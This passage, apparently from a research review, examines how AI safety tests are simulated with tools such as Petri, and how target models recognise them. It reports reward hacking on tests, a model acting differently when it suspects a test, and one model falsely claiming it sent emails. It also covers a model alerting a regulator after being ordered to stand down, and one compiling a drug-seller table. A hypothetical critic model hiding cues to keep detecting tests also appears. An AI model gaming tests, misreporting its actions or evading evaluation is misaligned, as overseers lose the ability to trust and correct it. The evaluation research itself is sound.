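This is consistent with evidence building up over a conversation, since more information usually takes more messages. But the tasks also become more complicated, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Passing is also a lenient standard, because a conversation can pass even if two of the three detectors reject it. The strictest detector was trained on output from the simulator it was judging. On average, it gave UserLM-2.0's conversations a 9.4% chance of being real, compared with 96.4% for real ones. Before reinforcement learning, the model's average was 25.3%. This training raised the overall pass rate slightly, from 68.2% to 71.8%, but made the simulator easier for a specialised detector to identify.

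One possible reason is that a simulator can learn to exploit a discriminator's weaknesses instead of becoming more human. When Gul and colleagues kept the discriminator fixed, the simulator settled on a narrow range of message lengths and turn counts that the discriminator misclassified as human, so they retrained the discriminator every 25 steps. Using a language model as the judge worked worse than giving no reward for naturalness. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*, got good results from a language-model judge, but their judge scored individual responses and had access to the real user's history. They measured success with language models and people, not with a detector trained on the simulator's output.

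Some simulated conversations do fool people from beginning to end. Chen and colleagues trained their simulator, TRACER, on real customer-service chats of 3 to 15 turns and rewarded it for matching how real customers' interest rose and fell. When annotators compared a real and a simulated conversation with the same customer profile, they picked the real one 49.5% of the time, compared with over 98% when general models simulated the customer. They picked it 61.8% of the time against a version of TRACER trained only to imitate customers' messages, so modelling how the conversation develops appears to have helped.

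TRACER's success may not carry over to other settings. Its chats were short, the business's agent followed a standard procedure, and people are often worse than trained software at telling simulated users from real ones. In another test of simulated users, *MIMESIS* (2026) reports that a judge's accuracy on its best trained simulator was still 38.7 percentage points away from chance. The figure for Claude Opus 5 was 42.3, although its writing style was rated closer to that of real users. Neither TRACER nor UserLM-2.0 has to imitate someone working with files and tools for hours.

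### How much of the evidence a model uses

A target model is unlikely to use all the evidence in a session, because it is also working on the task and doesn't have the actual rate at which real shopkeepers say thanks. If it used only a tenth of the evidence in the worked example, the typical odds after 200 turns would be 2.7 to 1 instead of 22,000 to 1.

The AISI coding experiments suggest that models may use very little evidence to tell simulated sessions from real ones. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the simulated session in 62% of side-by-side comparisons on ordinary tasks. If the log-likelihood ratios follow a bell curve, that accuracy corresponds to about 0.1 nats of evidence for the whole session, the same amount as two turns of the shopkeeper example. The transcripts may contain far more evidence than this one model used.

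The evidence also matters only until the model makes the decision the tester wants to observe. If the shopkeeper's model can edit the check in the fifth turn, it doesn't matter for that decision that the session looks suspicious by the fiftieth. But some tests need a long session, such as a test of whether a model starts cutting corners after dozens of failed repairs.

Long ordinary stretches can even help hide a test. Most tests might be short, so a model could reasonably take a long, uneventful session as a sign of real use. Suppose sessions of a certain length are five times as common in deployment as in testing, so that their length gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of real use. If each simulated turn adds 0.05 nats of evidence that the session is a test, about 32 turns cancel this advantage. A long ordinary stretch therefore helps the tester only if it contains very little such evidence,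 as it might if it came from a real session. The advantage would also shrink if long tests became common.

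## Why are users' documents and the variety of real requests hard to invent?

A coding agent often reads far more text in a user's files than in the user's messages, and those files contain leftovers from earlier work. The shopkeeper's project folder might contain her import script, an older copy named import_old2, settings for a payment company she left in 2023 and a comment by the freelancer who wrote the first version. The model needs almost none of this to fix the dates. Because a seed instruction about a date fault doesn't require these extra details, a simulator that starts from one tends to produce the script, the failing check and little else.

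A company's contract file has the same kind of history. An amendment cites a clause by the number it had before the agreement was renumbered. A supplier signs under one name and sends invoices under another because of a merger. Half the contracts have expired, and two lawyers use different words for the same thing. A language model can easily write any one of these documents, but the simulator also has to invent the shared history they all depend on.

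People who generate business data add this disorder on purpose. Gruenbaum, Zavida and colleagues (2026), in *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon*, describe their employer's generator of fictional companies. Some of a company's employees have left, but their records remain under their names. The customer database contains duplicates, and for every customer it lists about ten prospects who never bought anything. The generator also adds flaws such as empty fields and inconsistent spellings to 3% of records.

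### A mailbox of 500 messages

Suppose a tester wants to see whether a model that handles a wholesaler's email would hide a late delivery from a customer. The test needs perhaps five messages. The tester adds 495 more to make the mailbox look real, and all 500 have to be consistent with each other.

| What has to agree | Example of a mistake |
|---|---|
| Replies and the messages they answer | A reply quotes a sentence that the original doesn't contain |
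| Times | A reply carries an earlier time than the message it answers |
| Staff | Someone who left in March signs an email in April |
| What each person knows | A driver mentions a complaint before anyone has told him about it |
| Amounts and reference numbers | The invoice and the payment reminder give different totals for one order |
| Attachments | An email says the new draft drops a clause, but the attached draft still has it |
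| Writing style | The accountant writes in fragments one week and in polished paragraphs the next |
| Silence | A customer whose order never arrived doesn't complain |

*OrgForge* (Flynt, 2026) simulates a company on about this scale. Its main run covers 60 days and contains 552 emails, 3,158 chat threads and 328 work tickets. An ordinary program decides what happens and records every event in a log, and a language model only writes the text. The program keeps a separate clock for each employee so that no reply comes before the message that prompted it. When someone leaves, the program hands over their urgent work and marks their customer accounts for reassignment. Customers write only if something in the company gives them a reason, so the gaps between their emails also fit the events. The log has 16,792 events, or about 30 for each email, though a third of them are automatic system measurements.

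A simpler method is to have a language model write each document after reading the earlier ones. Flynt compared the two methods on ten incidents, and the simpler one scored 0.46 lower, on a scale from 0 to 1, for agreement with the intended facts. The model would invent a detail in one document and then copy it into the next. Invented details matter less for realism than for tests with a known right answer, because documents that repeat the same detail still agree with each other. Such a detail gives the test away only if it contradicts something the tester fixed elsewhere, such as the total on an invoice.

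*SynthCorp* (2026) uses a similar method for company databases, simulating business events on a shared calendar so that tables, policy documents and catalogue entries match. Such systems can remove most contradictions, but a mailbox can match the log and still not resemble a real one. Flynt's customers write for one of six reasons, all of which make sense. Real customers also write to the wrong address, forward jokes and ask questions that the last email answered.

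### Giving the simulator real material

A tester can avoid inventing a project by supplying a real one. Kissane and colleagues gave Petri's simulator a library of real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, with an index and notes on how to use them. The simulator could browse the library and copy or adapt what it found. The researchers tried this on five scenarios about reward hacking, or satisfying a check without doing the work it is meant to measure. In each scenario, the target model was asked to fix a bug and told not to change the tests, including one that no fix could pass.

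They ran ten sessions per scenario, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as simulator, target model and discriminator. The library raised the average realism win rate from 4.6% with standard Petri to 32.8%, still about 17 points short of 50%.

Kissane and colleagues tested the system prompts and tools together, with and without the codebases, and both versions raised the win rate substantially. A good part of the gain therefore doesn't require real codebases. But because they didn't test the prompts and tools separately, the experiment doesn't show which resource contributed most.

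The discriminator's stated reasons suggest why the library helped. With real material, it cited a "too clean" test transcript much less often, and unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. But it cited inconsistent tool responses slightly more often, probably because a real project is more complicated and the simulator had trouble keeping track of it.

The library contained projects that closely matched the scenarios, including one with a real bug in Matplotlib, a widely used plotting program. With less relevant projects, the transcripts were only slightly less realistic, although the simulator more often ignored the library and invented a codebase. The library also helped on three ordinary coding tasks. It did little for a scenario in which the target model learned that it would be shut down and had a chance to prevent it, because the situation itself was implausible. The win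 rate for that scenario was near 0% with the library alone, 15.0% with only a rewritten seed instruction and 19.3% with both.

All 25 real sessions in the main comparison came from the first author's use of Claude Code, so, like the AISI team's sessions, they may not resemble other users' work.

Making the sessions more realistic didn't significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. This is weak evidence that realism makes no difference, because each version had only 50 sessions. If the model hacked the tests in about half of them, the experiment could easily have missed a true difference of 20 percentage points. Kissane and colleagues also suggest that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain a session is real, and these sessions were still far from convincing. When they repeated the experiment with Claude Sonnet 3.7, an older model known for reward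 hacking, the rate rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large.

### Real material can change the test itself

*Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, October 2026) found that extra material can change how much bad behaviour a simulator brings out. The study used GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.5 as Petri's simulators, and Grok 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash as the targets. It tested for reward hacking, sycophancy (approving a faulty code change under pressure) and harmful compliance (carrying out harmful instructions mixed in with ordinary ones).

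The simulator received a real codebase, transcripts of the target model's answers on a benchmark for similar behaviour, or nothing extra. The researchers chose the codebase, a tool for checking the security of database scripts, partly because it was too obscure for the simulator to recall easily. They ran 20 sessions of up to 60 turns for each combination. Three other models scored the target's behaviour from 1 to 10, with higher scores meaning more of the bad behaviour.

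| Behaviour | Simulator | Target model | Nothing extra | Real codebase | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek | 1.7 | 1.4 | 4.8 |
| Reward hacking | GPT-5.6 | Grok | 1.7 | 1.6 | 6.1 |
| Reward hacking | Grok | DeepSeek | 3.9 | 1.8 | 7.0 |
| Reward hacking | Grok | Grok | 4.8 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 | DeepSeek | 5.7 | 4.1 | 7.1 |
| Sycophancy | GPT-5.6 | Grok | 3.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 |
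| Sycophancy | Grok | DeepSeek | 7.4 | 6.5 | 7.6 |
| Sycophancy | Grok | Grok | 2.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Harmful compliance | Grok | DeepSeek | 7.7 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Harmful compliance | Grok | Grok | 6.5 | 3.8 | 5.0 |

Only reward hacking showed a consistent pattern. The codebase sharply lowered the scores when Grok was the simulator, but the scores with GPT-5.6 were already close to the minimum of 1 and had little room to fall. On sycophancy, the codebase lowered DeepSeek's score by 1.6 points and raised Grok's by about as much, even with the same simulator. With 20 sessions per combination, some of these differences may be chance, but the overall tests for all three behaviours showed that the material's effect depended on the pair of models. The harmful-compliance results for GPT-5.6 are missing because OpenAI's safeguards refused its requests as a possible cybersecurity risk when it didn't have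 the codebase.

The transcripts raised reward hacking in all four pairs, but most of the increase came from the abstract of the benchmark's paper alone. The researchers had included the abstract to explain the transcripts, and it describes how models cheat on impossible tasks. With Kissane and colleagues' seed instructions, the transcripts no longer raised the scores, probably because those instructions already told the simulator to include an impossible test.

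The codebase's effect was more robust. Reward hacking fell in three of the four pairs with Kissane and colleagues' instructions and library of real material. It didn't fall significantly when Slater and colleagues used the original study's yes-or-no grading, so the earlier finding of no change may be partly due to that coarse grading.

Slater and colleagues suggest that the codebase may have limited the simulator's creativity, so that it built a weaker temptation, or that the target models may have taken fewer shortcuts because the project looked real. The second explanation fits the realism ratings, which rose by more than a point only in the two reward-hacking pairs where the codebase clearly reduced the behaviour. But the first could produce the same pattern, since a weaker temptation also looks less staged. The follow-up used a version of the library without ready-made impossible tests,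 so some simulators may have set tasks that the model could solve honestly. A tester who adds real documents and sees a lower score therefore can't assume that the model behaves better in realistic settings.

### Why invented requests resemble each other

A tester also needs many different situations. A language model asked for them in separate requests tends to repeat ideas, because each answer is generated without access to the earlier ones. If the model's most likely idea for a small-business coding problem has a probability of 40%, about 20 of 50 requests will return it.

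Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured this kind of repetition with 100 open-ended requests taken from real users' chats. They put each request to each model 50 times and compared the meanings of the answers on a scale where identical answers score 1. In 79% of cases, the average similarity was above 0.8. Answers from different models were also similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82, so using several models adds only limited variety. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote the same three-part motto for a self-help page, word for word.

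These scores exaggerate how alike the ideas are. Jiang and colleagues compared them with scores for unrelated answers, which fall between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two answers to the same request share a topic and usually a style. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some ideas are still repeated.

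Counting ideas directly also shows that models often repeat the same ones. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, and 80.5% of the 750 answers mentioned a river. People might choose the river almost as often, since it is one of the oldest metaphors for time. The researchers collected answers from crowdworkers to find out, but suspected that language models had written most of them. Testers who invent user requests have a better comparison available in chat logs.

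### Ways to make the requests more varied

One possible remedy is to change how the model picks its words. Jiang and colleagues tried min-p sampling, which adjusts the cut-off for unlikely words according to the model's confidence, but 61.2% of response pairs still scored above 0.8 for similarity. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that min-p may never have increased variety, so its failure is weak evidence about other methods.

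Changing the wording of the request worked better. Telling the model that it was a poet known for startling images nearly tripled one measure of variety across all the answers. The most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that could be classified. But the effective number of different ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. A tester who checked only the similarity scores might think the problem was solved when the models were mostly using new words for the same few ideas.

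A tester can make a model produce more varied ideas by using an attribute grid, which means listing the features that should vary and requesting every combination. Gruenbaum and colleagues combined ten industries with six company sizes to get 60 companies. This stops the model from returning the same company each time, but it may still give all 60 the same kind of problem, because the grid varies only the listed features. The grid also represents every combination equally, while real customers are never spread so evenly.

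Choosing features independently also loses the connections between them. Large customers usually file more support tickets than small ones, for example, but a generator can get both distributions right and still miss that relationship. Gruenbaum and colleagues check for this by shuffling each column of a generated table separately, then training a classifier to tell the unshuffled rows from the shuffled ones. If the classifier can't, the table lacks the connections that real data would have.

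Personas, which are short descriptions of invented people, supply many features at once. *PersonaFactory* (2026) offers 743,010 of them from 177 countries, but they are younger, better educated and more at ease with technology than the general population, and too many are students or technology workers. These skews might matter less for coding tests than for tests about medical advice. *DeepPersona* (2025) adds that synthetic personas often lack the depth of real people's profiles. A persona that says only "a 52-year-old florist in Porto" also leaves the simulator to invent the files in her folder.

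### Plausible items in an implausible set

An early version of Gruenbaum and colleagues' generator wrote 74,167 lines of recorded phone calls for one large simulated company using only 42 sentences. Any one line might seem real to a reader, but it would not be believable for the company's staff to say the same sentence 2,936 times. Other simulated companies had customers with exactly equal numbers of records, or events at perfectly regular intervals. Their detector found at least one such pattern in 55.2% of records from the early version and in none from the revised one. As they acknowledge, this shows only that the patterns they looked for are gone. In the revised data for the company with the phone calls, one sentence still appears 631 times.

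Documents can reveal such repetition within a single session, because a mailbox or customer database contains many items. If a simulator starts 30% of emails with "I hope this finds you well", but a real wholesaler's staff start only 5% that way, a simulated mailbox of 500 emails will contain the phrase about 150 times instead of 25.

Matching real frequencies would fix this, but situations that are rare in real use would then be just as rare in tests. Suppose one real session in 10,000 involves a folder with someone else's medical records. The tester might include 50 such sessions in a set of 1,000 and count each at 1/500 of its normal weight when estimating how often the model misbehaves in real use. That corrects the estimate, but these sessions are still 500 times as common in the set as in real use.

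*Persona Generators* (2026) argues that variety and realism need not conflict. Its best generator covered 62.9% of the range of real people's answers to a personality questionnaire, compared with 51.5% for an existing collection of personas, and it also matched the frequencies of real answers more closely. This is expected if a generator starts out missing whole kinds of people, because adding them improves both measures. Variety and realism conflict later, when the generator can produce rare kinds of people and the tester has to decide how often it should.

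### Limits on using real documents

Real mailboxes would be the most realistic test inputs, but companies' records are confidential. Gruenbaum and colleagues note that developers can't use a customer's records to test software, and that training a generator on them would also breach confidentiality. The public alternatives are poor. Flynt points out that the best-known collection of company email, from Enron, is two decades old and comes from a single, highly unusual company. A newer collection, Avocado, contains email but no related tickets, customer records or accounts.

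Consent is harder to get for documents than for chats. The shopkeeper can agree to share her messages to a coding agent, but her folder also contains her customers' names and addresses, and a mailbox contains letters from people who have never heard of the tester. Removing personal details helps protect these people, but replacing every name with a placeholder creates one of the cues that reveal a test. Documents can be a problem even when testers have recorded sessions. OpenAI's study of simulated deployment, for example, excluded file attachments.

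Public codebases avoid most of these difficulties, which may be why the clearest gains from real material have come in coding tests. But they are an imperfect substitute for private work, because people usually tidy code before they publish it, and a target model may have memorized a popular project in training, including how its developers fixed the bug. For private work, researchers have mostly used their own sessions, as Kissane and colleagues and the AISI team did, because they can consent to this themselves.

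## How far can better simulators close the gap?

Better simulators have made tests harder to recognise, but the stronger models in the largest study so far still picked out the simulated session in more than 90% of side-by-side comparisons. Most of the published work uses Petri. Anthropic has used it to assess every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5, so Petri's realism affects how informative those assessments are.

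### How a Petri test runs

Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced the tool with 111 seed instructions. A test based on the shopkeeper's date fault would run like this:

1. The tester writes the seed instruction.
2. The simulator plans the session, writes a system prompt and defines the tools.
3. The simulator sends the first message in the shopkeeper's name.
4. The target model replies or calls a tool. If it calls a tool, the simulator writes the output. If it replies, the simulator writes the shopkeeper's next message. This step repeats until the simulator ends the session or runs out of turns.
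5. A judge model scores the transcript for dozens of kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving the user.

The simulator can also return to an earlier point and try a different message, or write the opening words of the target model's reply.

Early versions of the simulator often asked leading questions or built obviously artificial scenarios. They invented tools with vague names such as "analyze_documents" and gave no hint of how they might work. Anthropic told the simulator to prefer common tools such as web search and email, which helped but didn't solve the problem. More specific seed instructions also helped, because models weren't very good at inventing scenario details from scratch. *Probing agent overeagerness* still lists contrived events and inconsistencies among the weaknesses of sessions built this way.

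### Sending implausible actions back

Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (January 2026) added a realism classifier, a language model that checks each of the simulator's actions before the target model sees it and sends implausible ones back for rewriting. Anthropic also revised the seed instructions by hand. It added specific and varied names and places, removed wording that suggested nobody was supervising the model, and moved opportunities for bad behaviour to later and less obvious points in the session.

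On Claude models, the classifier and the new seed instructions together cut the rate of stated suspicion by a median of 47.3%. The classifier alone cut it by 37.2% and the seed instructions alone by 21.7%. If the two worked independently, the combined cut would be about 51%, which is close to the measured 47.3%, so they seem to remove mostly different cues.

The figures cover only stated suspicion, which Anthropic had also used to choose its revisions. Anthropic expected unstated suspicion to fall too, but had no concrete evidence of how much.

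The classifier's strictness was also hard to set. It has to remove environment-driven cues, such as a clumsily planted temptation, but keep the task-driven cues that the test needs. The boundary between them isn't always clear, and the classifier sometimes rejects too much or too little.

### Why it pays to filter every turn

Checking each turn as the simulator writes it requires far fewer drafts than judging only finished sessions. Suppose a discriminator accepts half of the simulator's drafts, and each draft passes or fails independently of the others. The probability that all 30 turns of a session pass is 0.5^30, about one in a billion. If the tester instead discards each failed draft and asks for another, the average is two drafts per turn, or 60 for the whole session.

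| Share of drafts that pass | Complete sessions needed for one that passes | Drafts needed when filtering each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | About 800 | 38 |
| 50% | About 1.1 billion | 60 |
| 10% | 10^30 | 300 |

A simulator that usually fails could still produce an acceptable session at a reasonable cost, if the discriminator is good and some drafts pass.

### Critique refinement

Petri's classifier asks for a rewrite only when an action scores below a threshold. Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, had the simulator rewrite every action, with a copy of the target model as critic. They call this critique refinement, and it works as follows:

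1. The simulator drafts its next action, such as a user message or a tool response.
2. A copy of the target model reads the session so far, the draft and the seed instruction. It explains how to make the draft look more like real use.
3. The simulator writes a new version.
4. Another copy of the target model compares the two versions, each as a continuation of the same session, and picks the one that looks more like real use.
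5. The simulator revises the winner, and steps 2 to 4 repeat a fixed number of times.
6. Several of these chains can run in parallel. Their winners then meet in a knockout tournament.
7. The overall winner goes to the target model, whose response starts the next turn. The simulator's own record keeps only the winning draft.

The main version used four chains with two rewrites each. Every turn therefore took 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons, and a session could have 30 turns.

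Ahlqvist and colleagues ran it on 149 of Petri's seed instructions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the simulator. They compared the results with 20 WildChat conversations and 20 Claude Code sessions donated by research fellows. Each target model also served as the discriminator.

| Target model | Realism win rate, standard Petri | Realism win rate, critique refinement | Estimated cost, standard Petri = 1 |
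|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 21 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 23 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 18 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 29 |

The exact levels are unreliable, but 7% is so far below 50% that Opus 4.8 clearly still saw large differences.

Stated suspicion also fell, though GPT-5.5 had expressed very little to begin with. One of the researchers checked this by rating 65 transcripts that a judge model had flagged, mostly without knowing which method had produced them. Among 52 pairs of sessions built from the same seed instruction, the rater saw less suspicion with critique refinement in 31, more in four, and the same amount in 17. Some of these results depend on the assumption that unflagged transcripts contained no suspicion.

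A weaker discriminator can make simulated sessions seem more realistic than they are. In a variant that used probability scores instead of pairwise comparisons, Claude Haiku 4.5's realism win rate was 66% even before refinement, meaning it mistook the simulated session for the real one more often than not. Refinement raised Opus 4.7's win rate only from 3% to 11%. A tester who checked realism with a small, cheap model would learn little about whether a session could fool a stronger target.

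### What more computation buys

Repeated criticism helped much more than extra drafts. On a sample of 50 seed instructions, 16 rounds of criticism raised Sonnet 4.6's realism win rate from 9% to 34%. Choosing the best of up to eight drafts without criticism barely raised it.

The filtering arithmetic assumed that drafts pass or fail independently, and this result shows that the assumption is weak. If each draft had an independent 50% chance of passing, at least one of eight would pass in 99.6% of turns, and choosing among drafts should have worked well. But the drafts probably shared flaws, so there was often no good one to choose. A critique can identify a shared flaw, which the simulator can then remove.

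The gains still become expensive, because the win rate rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling of computation. If that continued from the figures in the table, Sonnet 4.6 would reach 50% at about 2,000 times the cost of standard Petri, or around $1,900 per test. Opus 4.8 would need about 39 more doublings, which is infeasible. This extrapolation is crude and may be optimistic, because the gains levelled off in the variant with probability scores.

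Ahlqvist and colleagues also tried spending a similar amount on longer tests. They gave the simulator 235 turns and let it go back and try different approaches, which typically produced five to nine versions of a session. The most realistic version reached a win rate of 18% for Sonnet 4.6, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same comparison. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, it was about as easy to spot as standard Petri. But the version with the worst behaviour showed more misbehaviour than critique refinement brought out. More attempts may therefore work better for finding failures, as long as the model isn't behaving well because it suspects a test.

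### What choosing turn by turn cannot repair

A method that improves only the next action can't fix flaws already in the session. When the critic compares two drafts, both follow the same earlier messages, so any flaw in those messages counts equally against both. For example, if the simulated shopkeeper has already explained the fault in suspiciously precise terms, that explanation stays in the session even if the next message is the best one possible.

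Some early choices also create problems that the simulator can't fix later. Suppose it writes a folder listing that includes a large backup of the shop's database. Ten turns later, the target model opens the backup, and the simulator has to invent thousands of orders that match everything else. Every draft may fail, even though the listing was realistic. The simulator would have to go back and change the listing, but Ahlqvist and colleagues had disabled that option to make the sessions easier to compare.

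Small differences, like the shopkeeper's extra thank-yous, can also pass the filter one at a time and add up over a session. Steps that are each believable can form a story that develops too neatly.

Selection can introduce its own error. Real users send many messages that look odd or out of place, and a simulator that always keeps the most realistic-looking draft will leave these out.

Finally, a test must give the target model a chance to misbehave. If the discriminator rejects every draft that includes such a chance, more filtering can only delay the chance or remove it.

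### Putting the target model in a real harness

Testers can run the model inside the real software that surrounds it in use, so the simulator doesn't have to imitate that software. Ahlqvist and colleagues built DISH (Deployment-Imitating SWE-Agent Harness), which runs the target model inside Claude Code or its OpenAI or Google equivalent and intercepts the traffic between the product and the model. The target model receives the product's own system prompt, tool definitions and reminders, while the simulator writes the user's messages and the tool responses.

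In tests of DISH on 12 seed instructions for coding agents and a reworded version of each, the realism win rate rose from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.1% to 3% for GPT-5.5. It rose by one or two percentage points for Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which could be chance. Adding four rounds of critique refinement gave all five models their highest win rates, including 9% for GPT-5.5.

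The harness text explains only part of this improvement. When the researchers removed it from the transcripts before the comparison, most models still rated the DISH sessions as more realistic than standard ones, though Gemini's gain disappeared. DISH barely changed the suspicion that models stated, perhaps because the seed instructions mostly described unusual, high-stakes situations. Critique refinement reduced it. On a scale from 0 to 1, Opus 4.7's suspicion score fell from 0.31 with DISH alone to 0.01 with both.

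To test how much the unusual situations mattered, the researchers took the first user message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions and had the simulator re-create what followed. The discriminator then compared each re-creation with the original. Critique refinement helped all four models tested and DISH helped three, but using both was not reliably better than using one. With the better single method, win rates for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 stayed below 20%.

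So a large difference remained even with an ordinary, genuine task and a real harness. The most likely causes are the invented files and tool responses. This result is less encouraging than the AISI case study, in which Opus 4.5 identified the simulated session in only 62% of comparisons on ordinary tasks. However, the two studies used different models, real sessions and methods of comparison, and a discriminator that sees the original session has an unusually good reference. When Opus 4.8 compared each re-creation with all 50 real sessions instead of only its original, the win rate was 27.1% with critique refinement and 29.0% with DISH.

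### The price of realism

Making a session more realistic can make it a worse test. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judge models score, from 0 to 1, how faithfully the simulator carried out each seed instruction. For GPT-5.5, the score fell from 0.88 with standard Petri to 0.73 with critique refinement, and it fell less for the other models.

GPT-5.5's criticism caused most of the drift. On ten seed instructions that were especially prone to drift, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time. Faithfulness recovered only when Opus 4.8 was the critic. About 49% of Opus 4.8's critiques mentioned the test's specific purpose, compared with about 9% of GPT-5.5's. If that purpose is ignored, the easiest way to make a suspicious request look real is to ask for something more innocent.

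All of this happened despite three safeguards. The critic was told not to contradict the seed instruction, the simulator got a reminder every turn, and both were prompted halfway through the session to get on with the test. But the gains in realism remained when the researchers looked only at seed instructions that the simulator had followed about as faithfully as before, so drift doesn't explain them away.

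A test can also stay faithful to its purpose but fail because the target model doesn't notice the opportunity to misbehave. After the changes in Petri 2.0, several models took drastic action on their own initiative less often. Anthropic read the transcripts and found that some models had missed or ignored opportunities that now appeared later, among ordinary material. If the shopkeeper's model never discovers that it can edit the check, its good behaviour doesn't show whether it would.

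Lower misbehavior scores are therefore ambiguous. Slater and colleagues faced this ambiguity when using a real codebase reduced reward hacking. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite a study of Gemini agents by Lindner and colleagues in which more realistic environments and fewer nudges brought measured sabotage close to zero. The agents may be safer than earlier tests suggested, or the new tests may have given them less reason to misbehave.

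### Different models, different changes

Critique refinement raised the overall misbehaviour scores of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash but lowered GPT-5.5's. The researchers studied the transcripts of the Claude models and GPT-5.5 most closely. For both the Claude models and GPT-5.5, harmful requests became less open and arrived more gradually, the simulator applied less pressure, and sessions lasted longer. The share of GPT-5.5's sessions that reached the 30-turn limit rose from 18% to 72%.

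Sonnet 4.6 was more likely to go along with harmful requests when they looked like routine work. One seed instruction made it the shopping assistant of an illegal drug market. In the standard version, the system prompt openly described the market as illegal, and Sonnet refused a blunt request for MDMA nine times. In the refined version, the system prompt read like one for an ordinary online shop, and the user wrote like an ordinary customer. Sonnet searched for sellers and returned a ranked table, then wrote in the next turn that it should have refused. Across the whole set, the number of transcripts in which Sonnet clearly went along with something harmful or false rose from 4 to 19.

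Opus 4.8's new failures came largely from longer sessions with more tools. It told one user that it had sent a compliance notice to two people, although it had no email tool and had only written a file. It had little opportunity to make such mistakes in the shorter standard sessions.

GPT-5.5's score fell mainly because the refined sessions removed the circumstances that had provoked its behavior. In one standard session, it monitored a power station and found that real emissions were far higher than those reported to the regulator. It alerted the regulator without being asked, then did so again after being ordered to stand down. In the refined session, no emissions limit had been broken and the plant manager was available. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the approved channel and left the decision to management. In Sonnet's refined version of the same test, a crisis did occur when no manager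 was available, and Sonnet alerted the regulator.

These changes don't show how much suspicion of a test had been affecting the models' behaviour. A request for drugs that looks like ordinary shopping is less suspicious, but also harder to recognise as harmful. As the power station case shows, two models given the same seed instruction can also face quite different situations, because each target model criticises the drafts for its own test. Their refined scores are therefore a poor basis for ranking them.

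### The target model as its own critic

The target model is an obvious choice of critic, since the test needs to seem real only to that model. But its criticism may miss some of the cues that affect its behaviour, because a model can react to a cue without being able to describe it. The pairwise choice partly avoids this problem, because the critic can pick the more realistic draft without explaining why. That works only if the drafts differ in the relevant cue. If every draft contains it, the critic has to describe it before the simulator can remove it.

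The design of the comparison prompt shows how easily a cue can be overlooked. The researchers tried a detailed prompt that asked about the session's purpose, the tools and whether the user was human. They left the user question out of the final version, partly because models had never mentioned a simulated user when they voiced suspicion, but a model could still react to signs of a simulated user without mentioning them.

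A model could also withhold a cue deliberately. Suppose it is trying to behave well in tests and badly in deployment, and has detected that simulated file sizes are slightly wrong. As critic, it could report every flaw except the file sizes. The copies wouldn't need to communicate, because they have the same weights and might independently settle on the same plan. The realism win rate would then rise, but the model could still reliably recognise tests. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of such reasoning and expect they could detect it in current models, but they did not investigate it.

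A simulator could also learn to score better with one critic without becoming more realistic in general. To check this, the researchers had GPT-5.5 judge the coding sessions made for Opus 4.8, and Opus 4.8 judge those made for GPT-5.5. The improvements from critique refinement and DISH appeared under both judges, so they are unlikely to be due to a quirk of one model, though both models could miss the same flaws.

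Testers could plant known flaws in some drafts and check whether the critic identifies them. They could also train a detector on refined and real sessions, which might find differences that neither model identifies. UserLM-2.0, the trained user simulator, became easier for one such detector to spot after learning to fool a different discriminator. Ahlqvist and colleagues measured realism only with prompted language models, which would not have revealed a similar problem in their refined sessions.

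## Can recorded traffic replace invented inputs?

For ordinary chat, recorded conversations can replace nearly everything a simulator would otherwise invent. They work less well when the model uses tools, because a recording contains only the responses to the tool calls the old model made. They also can't be used to test how a model would handle a situation that no user has yet brought to it.

Suppose the shopkeeper with the date fault lets the developer keep her sessions. A tester can then find out how the next model would treat her request by keeping the real session up to and including her latest message and replacing the old model's reply with one from the new model. This is called replay, and the fixed part of the session is called the prefix.

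### How replay works

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI published in June 2026, tested replay on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They came from four models, GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. The method has five steps:

1. The researchers pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the model now in use. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and drop the rest.
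2. The new model writes the next response, in an environment as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. For each known kind, a language model with fixed instructions grades the responses. The share it flags is the forecast of how often the new model will misbehave in this way after release.
5. After the release, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates with the forecasts.

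The last step, checking the test result against a real rate, is rarely possible with invented tests. Nobody expects a model to cheat as often in real use as it does in a scenario designed to tempt it.

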